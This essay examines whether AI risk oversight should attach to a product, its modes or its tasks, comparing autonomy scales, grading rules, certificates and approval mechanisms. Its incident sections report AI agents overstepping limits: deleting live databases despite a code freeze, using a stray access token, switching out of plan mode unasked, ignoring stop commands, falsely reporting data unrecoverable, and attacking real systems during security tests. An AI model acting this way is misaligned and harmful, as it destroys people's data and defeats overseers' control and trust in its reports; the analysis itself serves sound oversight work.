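# Should AI Risk Oversight Attach to the Product, the Mode or the Task?

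## What does it mean to oversee a product, a mode or a task?

Artificial intelligence (AI) products once did mostly one thing each. A chatbot answered questions, and the person who asked decided what to do next. Many current products do several things under one name. In a single window, a user can ask a question, approve the software's steps as it carries out a piece of work, or leave it running overnight. Geo News' *OpenAI unveils AI agent to complete work tasks across apps* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that in July 2026 OpenAI added to its ChatGPT chatbot an agent, ChatGPT Work, that carries out tasks across applications and files. Microsoft is also putting Chat and Cowork, which does work on the user's behalf, on one starting screen in its Copilot assistant.

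Anyone who oversees the risks of such a product, whether a regulator, an outside tester or the company that makes it, has to decide whether to oversee the whole product, the mode in use or the task someone has set. These options can lead to different conclusions about risk. A product that is harmless in most uses may have one mode that can do serious damage, and a mode that is fine for sorting a folder may be a poor way to decide who gets a job interview.

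### Products, modes, tasks and actions

A product is whatever a company sells or offers under one name, including all its modes, tools and settings. A model is the trained AI that a product runs on, and one model may run many products. A mode is a setting of the product that determines what the AI may do and when a person must approve what it does. A task is a piece of work someone gives the AI, such as ranking job applicants. An action is one step with an effect outside the conversation, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

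*Trustworthy agents in practice*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, describes a user asking Claude to submit the receipts from a business trip. The software breaks this single task into steps. It transcribes each photo, extracts the amount and the vendor, categorises the expense and submits it through the user's company system. Only the submission is an action in the sense above, since the other steps change nothing outside the conversation.

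Software of this sort is usually called an "agent". *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) shows that researchers and companies have never agreed on what the word means. Here, an agent is software that contains one or more AI models and takes actions in some environment. Anthropic divides an agent into four components: the model, the tools it can use, the environment it runs in, and a "harness", meaning the instructions and guardrails the model operates under. A mode depends mostly on the harness, so a developer can add or loosen a mode without changing the model.

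Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is a single product with several modes that differ in how actions are checked. According to Anthropic's documentation, manual mode stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. A more permissive mode allows file edits in the working folder without approval. Plan mode researches and proposes changes but ordinarily doesn't edit files until the user approves the plan. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place, and a bypass mode removes nearly all the checks.

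The units nest, but only loosely. A model sits inside a product, the product has modes, a user sets a task in some mode, and the task consists of actions. In Claude Code, a task can begin in one mode and end in another, because a user can approve a plan and move the session into auto mode with the same keystroke. Rules that block a particular tool apply in every mode. Separate isolation settings limit what an action can reach once it runs, so two people in the same mode may face quite different dangers.

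### Three duties

Oversight involves three duties that writers on the subject often treat as one. Someone has to assign an autonomy level, a grade for how far the AI works without a person. Someone has to test the AI before release to learn how it behaves and fails. A legislature or regulator has to decide which legal obligations apply, and to whom.

An autonomy level describes a system but doesn't show whether it does its work well or badly. A test provides evidence of that, but who must warn the people affected, keep records or pay for harm are legal questions. Legislators can settle them without mentioning autonomy levels in the law.

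*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, traces autonomy scales back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for remotely operating undersea equipment. It cites the levels of driving automation as proof that regulation can be based on a scale, and adds that higher autonomy calls for more rigorous governance controls. This is a plausible rule of thumb, but a company that followed only this rule would put heavier controls on an unattended program that sorts holiday photographs than on a chatbot that advises managers on whom to dismiss.

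The EU AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, separates the duties further. Its legal unit is the "AI system", which the European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, describes as a machine-based system that infers outputs from inputs and operates "with varying levels of autonomy", without setting out a scale of those levels. Obligations fall on the provider, who places a system on the market, and the deployer, who uses it under its own authority. Much depends on the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider means it to have. Testing is part of "conformity assessment", the Act's term for showing that a high-risk system meets its requirements.

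The best unit for grading may not be the best one for testing or for assigning legal duties. A regulator could, for example, grade modes, require tests of whole products and attach legal duties to tasks.

### Five levels of autonomy

The grades L1 to L5 come from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). The paper defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without the user's involvement, and it names each level after the role left to the user. Its example shows that the level can change while the capable model, its tools (such as web browsing and code execution), the computer that the agent shares with its user, and the user's request all stay the same. The request is for an account of how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022.

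At L1 the user is an *operator*. The user decides to start with a web search, read some reports and then look at data, while the agent suggests search terms, summarises a page on request and completes lines of code. The agent acts only when the user calls on it or approves. At L2 the user is a *collaborator*. The two work from a shared plan, in which the user might keep the data analysis and hand over the reading, and the user can take over the agent's share at any moment. At L3 the user is a *consultant*. The agent does most of the planning and the work, and the user answers questions about which literature deserves a closer look. The user can pause the agent and ask for changes but may be unable to take over.

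At L4 the user is an *approver*. The agent shows its plan without inviting comment and interrupts only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. The line between L3 and L4 is fine. In the example, the L3 agent may ask what the user needs from the report before writing it, whereas the L4 agent has already chosen a casual document with bullet points and asks the user to approve it. At L5 the user is an *observer*, who can read an activity log and can intervene only with an emergency off-switch.

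The scale is based on the argument that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has a low level of autonomy if its developers make it consult the user before every action, and a mediocre one can run alone if the job is simple and well defined. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which in practice depends heavily on the agent's tools. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background has high autonomy and low agency. A mode typically helps determine both, so two modes at the same level of autonomy can differ a good deal in the damage they allow.

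Autonomy is only partly separable from capability, because an organisation can always grant an agent less autonomy than it could handle but should not grant more. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), written from the oil company ExxonMobil, compares agents with employees who could do a job unaided but must still get it signed off. It uses two scales, one for what an agent can do and another for what the organisation allows. A reviewer first assesses the agent's capability, then weighs the potential impact of its actions, whether people can reverse them, and who would answer for them, before setting the allowed level. That level may not exceed the agent's capability, so an agent that can only complete tasks defined by humans may not receive the freedom to pursue open-ended goals.

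Usage data also provide some evidence. Anthropic reports that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, and that the growth was smooth across model releases. If capability alone had driven the growth, each new model should have produced a jump. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it concerns the extreme tail of one product, and Anthropic lists product improvements among the possible causes, along with growing trust and more ambitious tasks.

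Measuring an agent's level is a harder problem. Feng and colleagues propose running the agent first without help and then with increasing user involvement until it passes a set score, and assigning its level by how much help it needed. They connect this with "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body would state the highest level at which an agent may run. But an agent that fails because it lacks skill and one that halts because it lacks permission would both be rated lower, so a weak agent built to run alone could get the same grade as a strong one built to ask. The distinction between autonomy and capability seems sound to me for designing agents, but less secure when a tester has to infer it from results.

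### An invented workplace assistant

Suppose a company buys a workplace assistant with three modes. This product is hypothetical, but Microsoft's preview documentation for Copilot Cowork describes a similar one that sends email, reorganises files, runs prompts on a schedule and asks for approval before sensitive actions. The range of modes is also realistic. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) notes that a single chat interface can run from L1 to L4.

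In chat mode (L1), the assistant answers when an employee asks and can do nothing outside the conversation. In approve mode (L4), it plans and carries out a whole job but asks for approval before each action. In unattended mode (L5), it starts on a schedule and runs to the end, with a log and an off-switch.

Approve mode belongs at L4 because the assistant plans, reads and drafts by itself, and the user only approves or refuses the steps that have outside effects. Feng and colleagues list approval before actions among the controls for L1 too. The same approval prompts would belong to L1 if the user planned the work and called on the assistant for individual pieces of it.

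The company uses the assistant for four tasks.

| Task | Chat mode (L1) | Approve mode (L4) | Unattended mode (L5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise policies | An employee reads a summary and can check it against the policy | The assistant asks before posting the summary on the staff site | Summaries go up every week, and staff may rely on a mistake before anyone notices |
| Rank job applicants | A recruiter pastes in applications and gets a suggested order | The assistant gathers the applications and asks before entering its ranking in the hiring system | The ranking enters the hiring system before any person has seen it |
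| Send rejections | The assistant drafts a letter, which the recruiter sends | The assistant asks before sending each email | Emails go to everyone below a cut-off |
| Tidy files | The assistant suggests a set of folders | The assistant asks before each move or deletion | The assistant moves and deletes files overnight |

Under the EU AI Act, risk means the probability of harm combined with its severity, and both vary across the table. The protection a mode offers also depends partly on the person using it. Suppose 200 people apply for a job and the assistant wrongly marks 10 of them for rejection. In unattended mode, all 10 receive the rejection email. In approve mode, a recruiter who opens each application might catch 8 of the mistakes. A recruiter on the hundredth prompt of the afternoon might catch only 1, which makes approve mode barely safer than unattended mode. Feng and colleagues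 list this kind of rubber-stamping among the open problems of L4, and Anthropic reports that users sometimes tune out repeated prompts.

The risk in ranking changes less from mode to mode. Even in chat mode, a recruiter who trusts the suggested order may never read the applications at the bottom. Zheng and colleagues likewise argue that errors by agents that only advise can still degrade people's decisions. Much of the risk lies in the judgement itself, so withholding the power to act removes only part of it.

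Even when the mode is fixed at unattended, the risk varies with the task. If the assistant puts 10 files in the wrong folders, someone can move them back, but if it wrongly rejects 10 job applicants, they lose a chance at a job and will probably never learn why. The risk also varies within a task, since tidying files could include permanently deleting the only copy of a contract, which can't be undone. Zheng and colleagues accordingly treat reversibility as something to judge case by case. They consider a coding agent's changes to a version-controlled repository reversible, but not commands to an industrial chemical process.

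The L1 to L5 scale is also limited because it grades the role of the user, and the applicants are not users. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workplace AI, points out that the person working with an AI is not always the one who chose its autonomy level or who answers for the consequences. Here the recruiter works with the assistant, an administrator may have switched on unattended mode, the employer answers for the hiring, and the applicant has never seen the product. Unattended summaries and unattended rejections are both L5, although their mistakes harm different people.

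One response is to make the grade depend partly on the task. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) does this with its own five-level scale, where the same actor may receive different levels depending on the context and the authority a task requires. Under this approach, anyone grading the assistant's unattended mode would first need to know whether its job that night was the files or the rejections.

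## How should a product with several modes be given an autonomy level?

The workplace assistant has one mode at L1, one at L4 and one at L5. A buyer comparing products, or a regulator listing the most autonomous ones, would probably want a single level for the whole product. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a public database of 30 agents compiled by Staufer and colleagues, gives most products a range of levels instead.

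### How the AI Agent Index grades products

Staufer and colleagues started from 95 candidates, found by putting research queries to language models. To qualify, a product had to reach at least L2, make at least three tool calls by itself toward a broad goal, be able to change things on a computer, and handle varied, loosely specified work. It also had to matter by at least one measure, such as search traffic or a developer worth at least $1 billion. Finally, it had to be publicly available, general-purpose, and usable without programming skills. The cut-off date was 31 December 2025. Of the 30 products selected, 12 are chat products, 5 work mainly by operating a browser or device, and 13 are business platforms on which customers build agents for their own workflows.

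Seven of the paper's authors divided up 45 fields, including autonomy level, and each filled in their share for every product. A second annotator reviewed every entry. They worked from public documents and demonstrations and ran no experiments, so a grade reflects what is publicly known about a product's design. Developers had four weeks to correct their entries, but only 4 of the 30 entries drew substantive comments.

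The autonomy level often varied within a single product. Ordinary chat might be L1, while "deep research", in which the software searches and reads at length before writing a report, ranged from L3 to L5. Turn-based assistants such as Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT ranged from L1 to L3. Browser agents were at L4 or L5. Two of them, Browser Use's agent and Perplexity's Comet, gave the user almost no way to intervene once a task had begun.

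On business platforms, the autonomy level differed between building an agent and running it. The employee who sets up triggers and rules works at L1 or L2, with some help from the AI. The finished agent often runs at L3 to L5 and may start when an email arrives or a database changes. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, goes from L1–L3 during design to L5 when it runs on automatic triggers. A purchaser who judged Breeze by its setup would underestimate how autonomously it runs afterwards. The difference also makes a scale based on the user's role hard to apply, because the closest thing the running agent has to a user may be the person who built it.

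For platforms of this kind, the annotators recorded the default settings and the most capable agent that a customer could readily configure. This seems reasonable, since the platform's maker can't know what customers will build. They gave single products a range of levels. The AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry, for instance, runs from L1 in plan mode to L4 with automatic approval switched on. The two practices are similar, because the top of a range is also the grade of the most capable configuration.

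A product's autonomy range still depends on what counts as one product. The AI Agent Index gives *ChatGPT* a range of L1–L2 and *ChatGPT Agent* a range of L2–L4, although people use both through the same chat interface. If the annotators had treated them as one product, its range would have been L1–L4. The 2024 edition used broader entries. Casper, Bailey and colleagues explain in *Further Details* that different releases and configurations of a system shared one entry, even when they ran on different companies' models. A grade can also become outdated when the product changes. Since the Index graded the ChatGPT chatbot L1–L2, OpenAI has added ChatGPT Work to it.

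Developers publish little evidence to go with these levels. A system card is a document in which a developer describes a system, its tests and its safeguards. Staufer and colleagues found cards specific to the agent, rather than just the underlying model, for only four products: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. That count may be too high, because a case study in the same paper gives a count of only two, and the entry for Claude Code cites the card for a model, Opus 4.5. According to the AI Agent Index website, 13 agents had frontier levels of autonomy, and developers disclosed a safety evaluation of the agent itself for only 4 of them. These counts cover published documents, so some developers may have run tests and kept the results private. Even so, outsiders would in most cases have had very little evidence for checking a high grade.

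### Four rules and a worked case

As an invented example, suppose the company's staff use the workplace assistant for 100 sessions, where a session is one stretch of work in one mode.

| Mode | Level | Sessions | Actions per session | Total actions | Share of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | L1 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Approve | L4 | 8 | 10 | 80 | 17% |
| Unattended | L5 | 2 | 200 | 400 | 83% |

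A rule for assigning autonomy levels has to be hard to game as well as accurate, because a lower level would save the provider money once controls or responsibility for harm depend on it. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* calls for stricter controls at higher levels. The European think tank interface argues that responsibility for harm should shift towards developers when an agent's autonomy significantly limits the user's control, as British law already provides for automated vehicles.

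A *usage-weighted average* multiplies each level by its number of sessions and divides by the total:

(90 × 1 + 8 × 4 + 2 × 5) / 100 = 1.32

By this measure the assistant is barely more autonomous than a plain chatbot, yet two unattended sessions produced 400 of the 480 actions. If unattended use doubled to four sessions, the average would rise only to 1.39, while the number of actions would rise from 480 to 880. A provider could also lower the grade without making anything safer, since another 100 chat sessions would bring the average down to 1.16 without removing any of the 480 actions. A company with a popular free chatbot could therefore add an unattended mode with little change to its grade.

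Weighting by actions instead of sessions gives 4.83. This reflects the source of the effects better, but it ignores the 90 chats, including any in which a recruiter followed a bad ranking. It also counts moving a file the same as rejecting an applicant, and a provider could shrink the count by designing a single action that sends 200 emails.

A more basic objection to averaging is that L1 to L5 are ranks, so the step from L1 to L2 need not be the same size as the step from L4 to L5. A product that people use only at L3 and one that they use half at L1 and half at L5 would both average 3. Feng and colleagues give an example in which the step from L4 to L5 is small. In it, an L5 agent that can earn revenue alone poses similar risks to an L4 agent that can do so once a user clicks to approve.

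Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, propose a more careful method similar to averaging. They consider discrete levels too coarse and too dependent on the assessor's judgement. Instead, they use recorded interactions to score each task, based on whether someone handed it over outright, whether the agent stopped to consult, and whether the two worked on it together. They then combine the task scores into a score for an agent or a whole system. A company that tracked this score over time could notice an agent gradually consulting people less often, which a fixed grade would not show.

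They tested the score in a simulation of the beer distribution game, in which each stage of a supply chain orders stock from the next. Autonomy was only weakly linked to costs, and its effect depended on a stage's position in the chain. More autonomy helped upstream stages and hurt downstream ones, which a single score for the whole chain would hide. The method also needs records of the agent at work, and before release these can come only from trials. It looks more useful for monitoring a product than for grading a new one.

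The *default mode* rule gives L1 if the assistant opens in chat. It is easy to apply and describes what a new user will meet, but it leaves out all 480 actions because none took place in chat mode. A provider graded this way would have reason to ship a cautious default with a prominent switch to a more autonomous mode. A default also may not determine how much autonomy a product has. Breeze, for example, requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without it.

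The *highest mode* rule gives L5. An assessor can apply it before anyone has used the product, and a provider can't lower the grade with chat sessions or a safer default mode. But the assistant gets the same grade as a product that only runs unattended, even though 90 of its 100 sessions couldn't change anything outside the conversation. Once a product has one L5 mode, keeping people in safer modes doesn't improve its grade. The provider might do better to sell the unattended mode under another name, because two products with separate entries get separate grades.

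Someone also has to decide which modes count. Staufer and colleagues asked whether a customer could "readily" configure the agent. Under that test, a provider could put L5 behind an obscure setting and argue that it wasn't readily available. The modes that count may also differ between the product as sold and the product as deployed. If an employer disables unattended mode for all staff, the highest mode anyone there can reach is L4.

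A *full profile* lists each mode with its own level, as the table does. The provider could supply the modes and levels before release and add the usage columns later. A profile is less convenient than a single grade because, for example, anyone writing a purchasing rule that bars L5 products would have to specify whether it bars the whole assistant or only its unattended mode. The profile also leaves out the task, so a night of filing and a night of rejections get the same level.

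Providers would have an incentive to define modes broadly, and a mode doesn't always have one level. ChatGPT Agent's range of L2–L4 comes from behaviour within what a user would call a single mode. The user can take over the work (L2), the agent can ask for feedback (L3), and in some cases the agent can continue if no feedback arrives (L4). A profile would have to give each mode the highest level it can reach, which applies the highest-mode rule to each mode instead of to the whole product.

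Even so, the profile loses the least information, and it should be easy to produce because a provider already knows its own modes. If there is room for only one figure, the level of the highest readily available mode is the best substitute. It will overstate the autonomy of most sessions, but a buyer who sees L5 will at least ask which mode it refers to, which a buyer who sees 1.32 has no reason to do.

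### A scale that takes account of reversibility

All four rules assume that L5 is the right grade for the unattended mode, but it might not be if the mode is judged on Zheng and colleagues' scale of allowed autonomy, which runs from A1 to A5. At A1 an agent performs a small task when a person calls on it, and at A2 it gives advice. At A3 it carries out work under supervision, and each action needs a person's approval, a way to reverse it or a way to limit the damage. At A4 people set the goal and the limits but don't approve individual actions, some of which may be irreversible. At A5 the organisation delegates the decisions themselves and sets only the policy.

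| Use of the assistant | L1–L5 scale | A1–A5 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Chat mode, ranking applicants | L1 | A2 |
| Approve mode, sending rejections | L4 | A3 |
| Unattended mode, tidying files that the company has backed up | L5 | A3 |
| Unattended mode, sending rejections | L5 | A4 |

The grade for unattended filing is debatable. Zheng and colleagues describe A3 as an "eyes on" level, so someone would have to supervise the job, perhaps by checking the log each morning. The rejections belong at A4 because nobody can unsend them. They would reach A5 if the company let the assistant decide whom to reject under a general hiring policy.

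One mode therefore has two grades here, depending on the task, and the assistant as described never reaches the top of the scale. A provider couldn't label the product with such a grade, because Zheng and colleagues define the allowed level by how much accountability an organisation is willing to assume, and two customers could grade the same software differently. Their scale is useful to a company deciding what to permit, but much less useful for comparing products.

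Whether reversibility belongs in an autonomy grade is also debatable. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) uses two five-level scales, one for how the person and the agent share control and one for how far the agent's actions can reach. It puts reversibility on the second scale, on the grounds that whether someone can undo an action depends on the tool and how hard the action is to roll back, not on who authorised it. Unattended filing and unattended rejections would then have the same autonomy level but different agency levels.

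Two scales take more explaining than one, but they avoid an ambiguity in A3. A company might get that grade because an employee approves every action, or because nobody approves anything but there is a backup. These arrangements fail in different ways, so an overseer would want to know whether to check that the employee still reads the prompts or that the backup is complete.

### Autonomy certificates

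Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, digital documents that would officially record an agent's maximum level of autonomy. Each would be stored with the agent's metadata so that other developers and agents could look it up. The researchers suggest that government agencies such as the UK AI Security Institute, nonprofits such as the evaluator METR, or commercial firms could issue the certificates.

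To get a certificate, a developer would give the issuer a privately deployed working version of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The autonomy case is modelled on the safety case, in which a developer argues that a system is safe in a given setting. The issuer would run its own private tests, then either grant the certificate or ask for a revised agent or a revised case.

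The testing would be difficult. Feng and colleagues' procedure adds user help until the agent succeeds, so it measures the least help the agent needs. But a certificate requires evidence that the agent never acts with less human involvement than its level demands. To support an L4 certificate for the assistant's approve mode, a tester would have to try to get actions past the approval prompt and look for any setting that turns the prompts off.

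The certificate would apply to an agent with a particular technical specification, including its model, prompts and tools, in a particular operating environment. Feng and colleagues don't explain how modes fit in. An issuer that treated the whole workplace assistant as one agent would certify it at L5. This is the same as the highest-mode rule, and is of little use to a company that wants only the chat mode. But a mode can change an agent's prompts and tools, so the issuer could instead treat each mode as a separate specification and grant three certificates, at L1, L4 and L5.

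Separate certificates for each mode seem to suit the purpose better. Feng and colleagues expect testers to look harder at long-term planning in L4 and L5 agents, and at how L2 and L3 agents decide when to consult the user, so a product with modes at several levels would need more than one kind of test. An employer could also accept the certificates for the chat and approve modes but refuse the one for the unattended mode.

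Even a certificate for one mode in one environment would not specify which tasks the agent may do. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a more detailed attestation, called an operational envelope, which specifies the actions the agent may take, the subject areas in which it may reason, the conditions that must always hold and the regulatory rules that apply. A run complies only if every step satisfies all of these. An envelope for the assistant could allow unattended filing but forbid unattended rejections, a distinction that an "L5" certificate could not express. The framework also requires more test scenarios and a higher pass mark at each higher level of autonomy, but it offers no proof that the extra testing would be enough.

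Certificates would also need frequent renewal. Under Feng and colleagues' proposal, a change in the agent's specification or environment can invalidate the certificate. Their examples are a new tool that can alter a database and a move from a document editor to a shared whiteboard. The developer would then have to repeat the procedure, though more quickly if the change was minor. On business platforms, customers make such changes themselves, and neither they nor the platform's maker could write a complete autonomy case alone. Staufer and colleagues point out that the maker can't anticipate every setting in which customers will use the platform, and that customers can't inspect how the underlying model behaves.

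Withdrawing a certificate raises further problems. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which proposes certificates that work like a professional licence for agents, lists several questions that its design leaves open, including when unusual behaviour should trigger recertification and how to revoke a certificate after a safety incident. It also leaves open what an agent should do while its certificate is suspended, such as when the workplace assistant is halfway through a batch of rejection emails.

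## What happens when a product moves to a more autonomous mode?

A grade for each mode is useful only to someone who knows which mode is running, and the mode can change during a job. A mode escalation is a move to a more autonomous mode, such as from the workplace assistant's approve mode to its unattended mode. The user may not have caused the escalation or even noticed it.

### Who raises the autonomy

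| Who causes it | Example with the workplace assistant | Who may be unaware |
|---|---|---|
| User | A recruiter who is tired of prompts switches to unattended mode | The employer |
| Administrator | The IT department makes unattended mode the default for all staff | Staff who never open the settings |
| Provider | An update starts every new session in unattended mode | The employer and its staff |
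| Software | A fault moves a session out of approve mode halfway through a job | Everyone, until somebody reads the log |

An outsider can also cause an escalation, by manipulating the assistant or the people who control it.

The best evidence concerns users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on Claude Code sessions, which the company can follow from start to finish. It also uses a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a command) that other companies' software made through Anthropic's public interface. Anthropic can't link those calls into sessions, so it had to judge each one by itself.

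Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% among users who had reached 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic infers that people stop checking each action in advance and instead watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. It therefore advises governments not to require human approval of every action.

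The figures only partly support this. Anthropic sorted the reasons for interruptions, and in 17% of cases Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much, which has little to do with guarding against harm. Experience may also explain less of the rise in automatic approval than it seems to. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted to give Claude more autonomy from the start. Anthropic also points out that new accounts begin with manual approval, so some of the change is people adjusting the settings to their taste.

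The study covers one company's models, and its findings on experience come from programming, where people can test the output before they rely on it. A recruiter has no comparable way to test a ranking of job applicants. Claude estimated the human involvement in the tool calls, and it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. Even by those estimates, people had some involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Only 0.8% of calls appeared irreversible, but that is about 8,000 calls in the sample.

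Users can also give a product more autonomy without switching modes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt. Someone who checked only the mode would still see manual approval.

An administrator can make a more autonomous mode the default for a whole organisation. Garner Health used a central setting to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews actions.

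A provider can change the default mode for even more users. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that manual approval used to be the default in Claude Code. On 7 August 2026, the company announced that, starting a week later, new sessions on its individual and team plans would open in auto mode. Users who had never chosen a default would get a notice in the product, and some who had chosen one would get a prompt asking whether to switch. Defaults set by team administrators stayed in place. In October, Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

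Anthropic defends the new default on safety grounds. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, a research firm replaced one permission prompt in each coding session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, whereas auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, so on this evidence the more autonomous mode is also safer. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

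The comparison probably overstates auto mode's advantage a little, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose from a careless approval. Anthropic also compared real sessions and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. But it looked only at sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, and people may use the two modes for different work. Even so, the experiment's gap of 75 percentage points is hard to dismiss. A regulator who treated every move to a more autonomous mode as an added danger would have obstructed a change that probably made many users safer.

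Escalation by the software itself is harder to defend. Cursor, another programming tool, has a Plan mode, in which the agent should only propose changes, and an Agent mode, in which it makes them. A user's post on Cursor's forum, *I can't believe this bug is back again*, describes the agent switching itself from Plan to Agent mode without the user's request or approval. Cursor replied in the thread that it was already tracking this kind of bug. The software had registered a rejection of the switch and then put the agent in Agent mode anyway. An earlier post, *PLAN mode switches to AGENT mode without user input, causes extensive damage*, reports deleted files and almost 50 unwanted new ones.

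Cursor distinguished these faults from the one in *Catastrophic damage and chaos IN PLAN MODE*, where a user reported that the agent ran destructive commands while still in Plan mode. The mode's limits failed without any change in its label, so a record of mode switches would not have revealed the problem.

An approval requirement can also vanish if it exists only as an instruction. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, told an OpenClaw agent connected to her email to seek her approval. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her explanation that her inbox was so large that the software condensed its record of the conversation to save space, and in doing so "lost my original instruction". AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records her report that the agent tried to delete emails despite repeated commands to stop. Losing the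 instruction had in effect moved the agent from L4 to L5, although nobody had changed a setting.

### Incidents at Replit, Amazon and PocketOS

Replit sells a tool that builds software from a user's descriptions. In July 2025 its agent deleted the live database of an app that the business community SaaStr was building. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. The agent had direct access to the live data because Replit used a single database for testing and live use, which SaaStr hadn't realised. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had imposed a "code freeze" and given eleven warnings in capital letters, but Replit had no mode that could enforce the freeze. The agent also produced a false message that the data couldn't be recovered, but Lemkin later recovered it himself.

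Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. The company separated test databases from live ones, improved its tools for restoring data and promised a planning-only mode. Sawers (2025) reported in October that the planning-only mode was available.

Replit's agent had only one mode, so the incident involved no move to a more autonomous one. A mode rule would have helped only if it had required Replit to offer a read-only mode, and SaaStr doubts that even the new planning mode enforces a freeze. A task rule would probably not have helped either, because building an app sounds harmless and nobody asked the agent to delete anything. A product rule had the best chance of helping, because the shared database was part of Replit's basic design and a tester could have found the problem before release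 by trying the whole product with live data in it.

The facts are less settled in the case of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. GeekWire summarises a *Financial Times* report, based on four people familiar with the matter, about a 13-hour interruption in December 2025. The interruption was reportedly caused when engineers at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business, allowed Kiro to make changes and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention.

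Amazon blames "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. The interruption affected one service, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. The company has since made peer review mandatory for access to the live systems that customers use.

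The two accounts are compatible, since an agent can work unattended and also have permissions it shouldn't. If the newspaper's sources are right, a mode rule requiring a second person's consent before unattended work on live systems might have prevented the interruption. If the permissions were the whole problem, they would have been wrong in every mode, though an approval prompt might still have given an engineer a chance to notice the deletion. A product rule would have done little, because testing Kiro before release could not have revealed how Amazon would later configure one role. A task rule for changes to live systems comes closest to what Amazon adopted.

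Amazon has also had trouble with AI that only gave advice, which rules about autonomous modes would not cover. According to Amazon, one outage in its retail business involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to run their bookings, lost its live database in April 2026. Its founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Cursor's agent, running on the model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. When a login credential didn't match, the agent searched for another, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. The deletion took nine seconds. PocketOS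 fell back on a three-month-old backup, and the next morning customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were.

Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could delete data. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that narrower tokens existed but concedes that Railway's design didn't make it obvious which to pick. Railway later recovered the data. Its dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but deletions sent by a program took effect at once. Railway has now added the same delay to those deletions.

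Crane doesn't give Cursor's approval settings, so it is unclear whether anyone had switched the agent to a more autonomous mode. A mode rule would have worked only if it had forced the agent to stop before the deletion. A task rule would probably have let the job through as routine work on a test copy. A product rule for Cursor would have had to account for a powerful token in a stray file and another company's way of handling deletions. Railway's delay would have limited the damage in any mode, and it works just as well against a careless employee. Crane similarly argues that rules in an agent's instructions are only advisory, and that the systems an agent calls on must enforce the limits.

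### When the surroundings change and the mode does not

Anthropic described four incidents of a different kind in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Claude models were doing security exercises in which they had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told them in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left them connected. The models worked without human involvement for roughly 10 to 34 hours in each run, as the testers intended. The mode did not change, but actions that would have been harmless in a sealed environment reached real organisations.

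Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target.

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) treated the events as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models had also been reckless and had read the evidence selectively. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model continued much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

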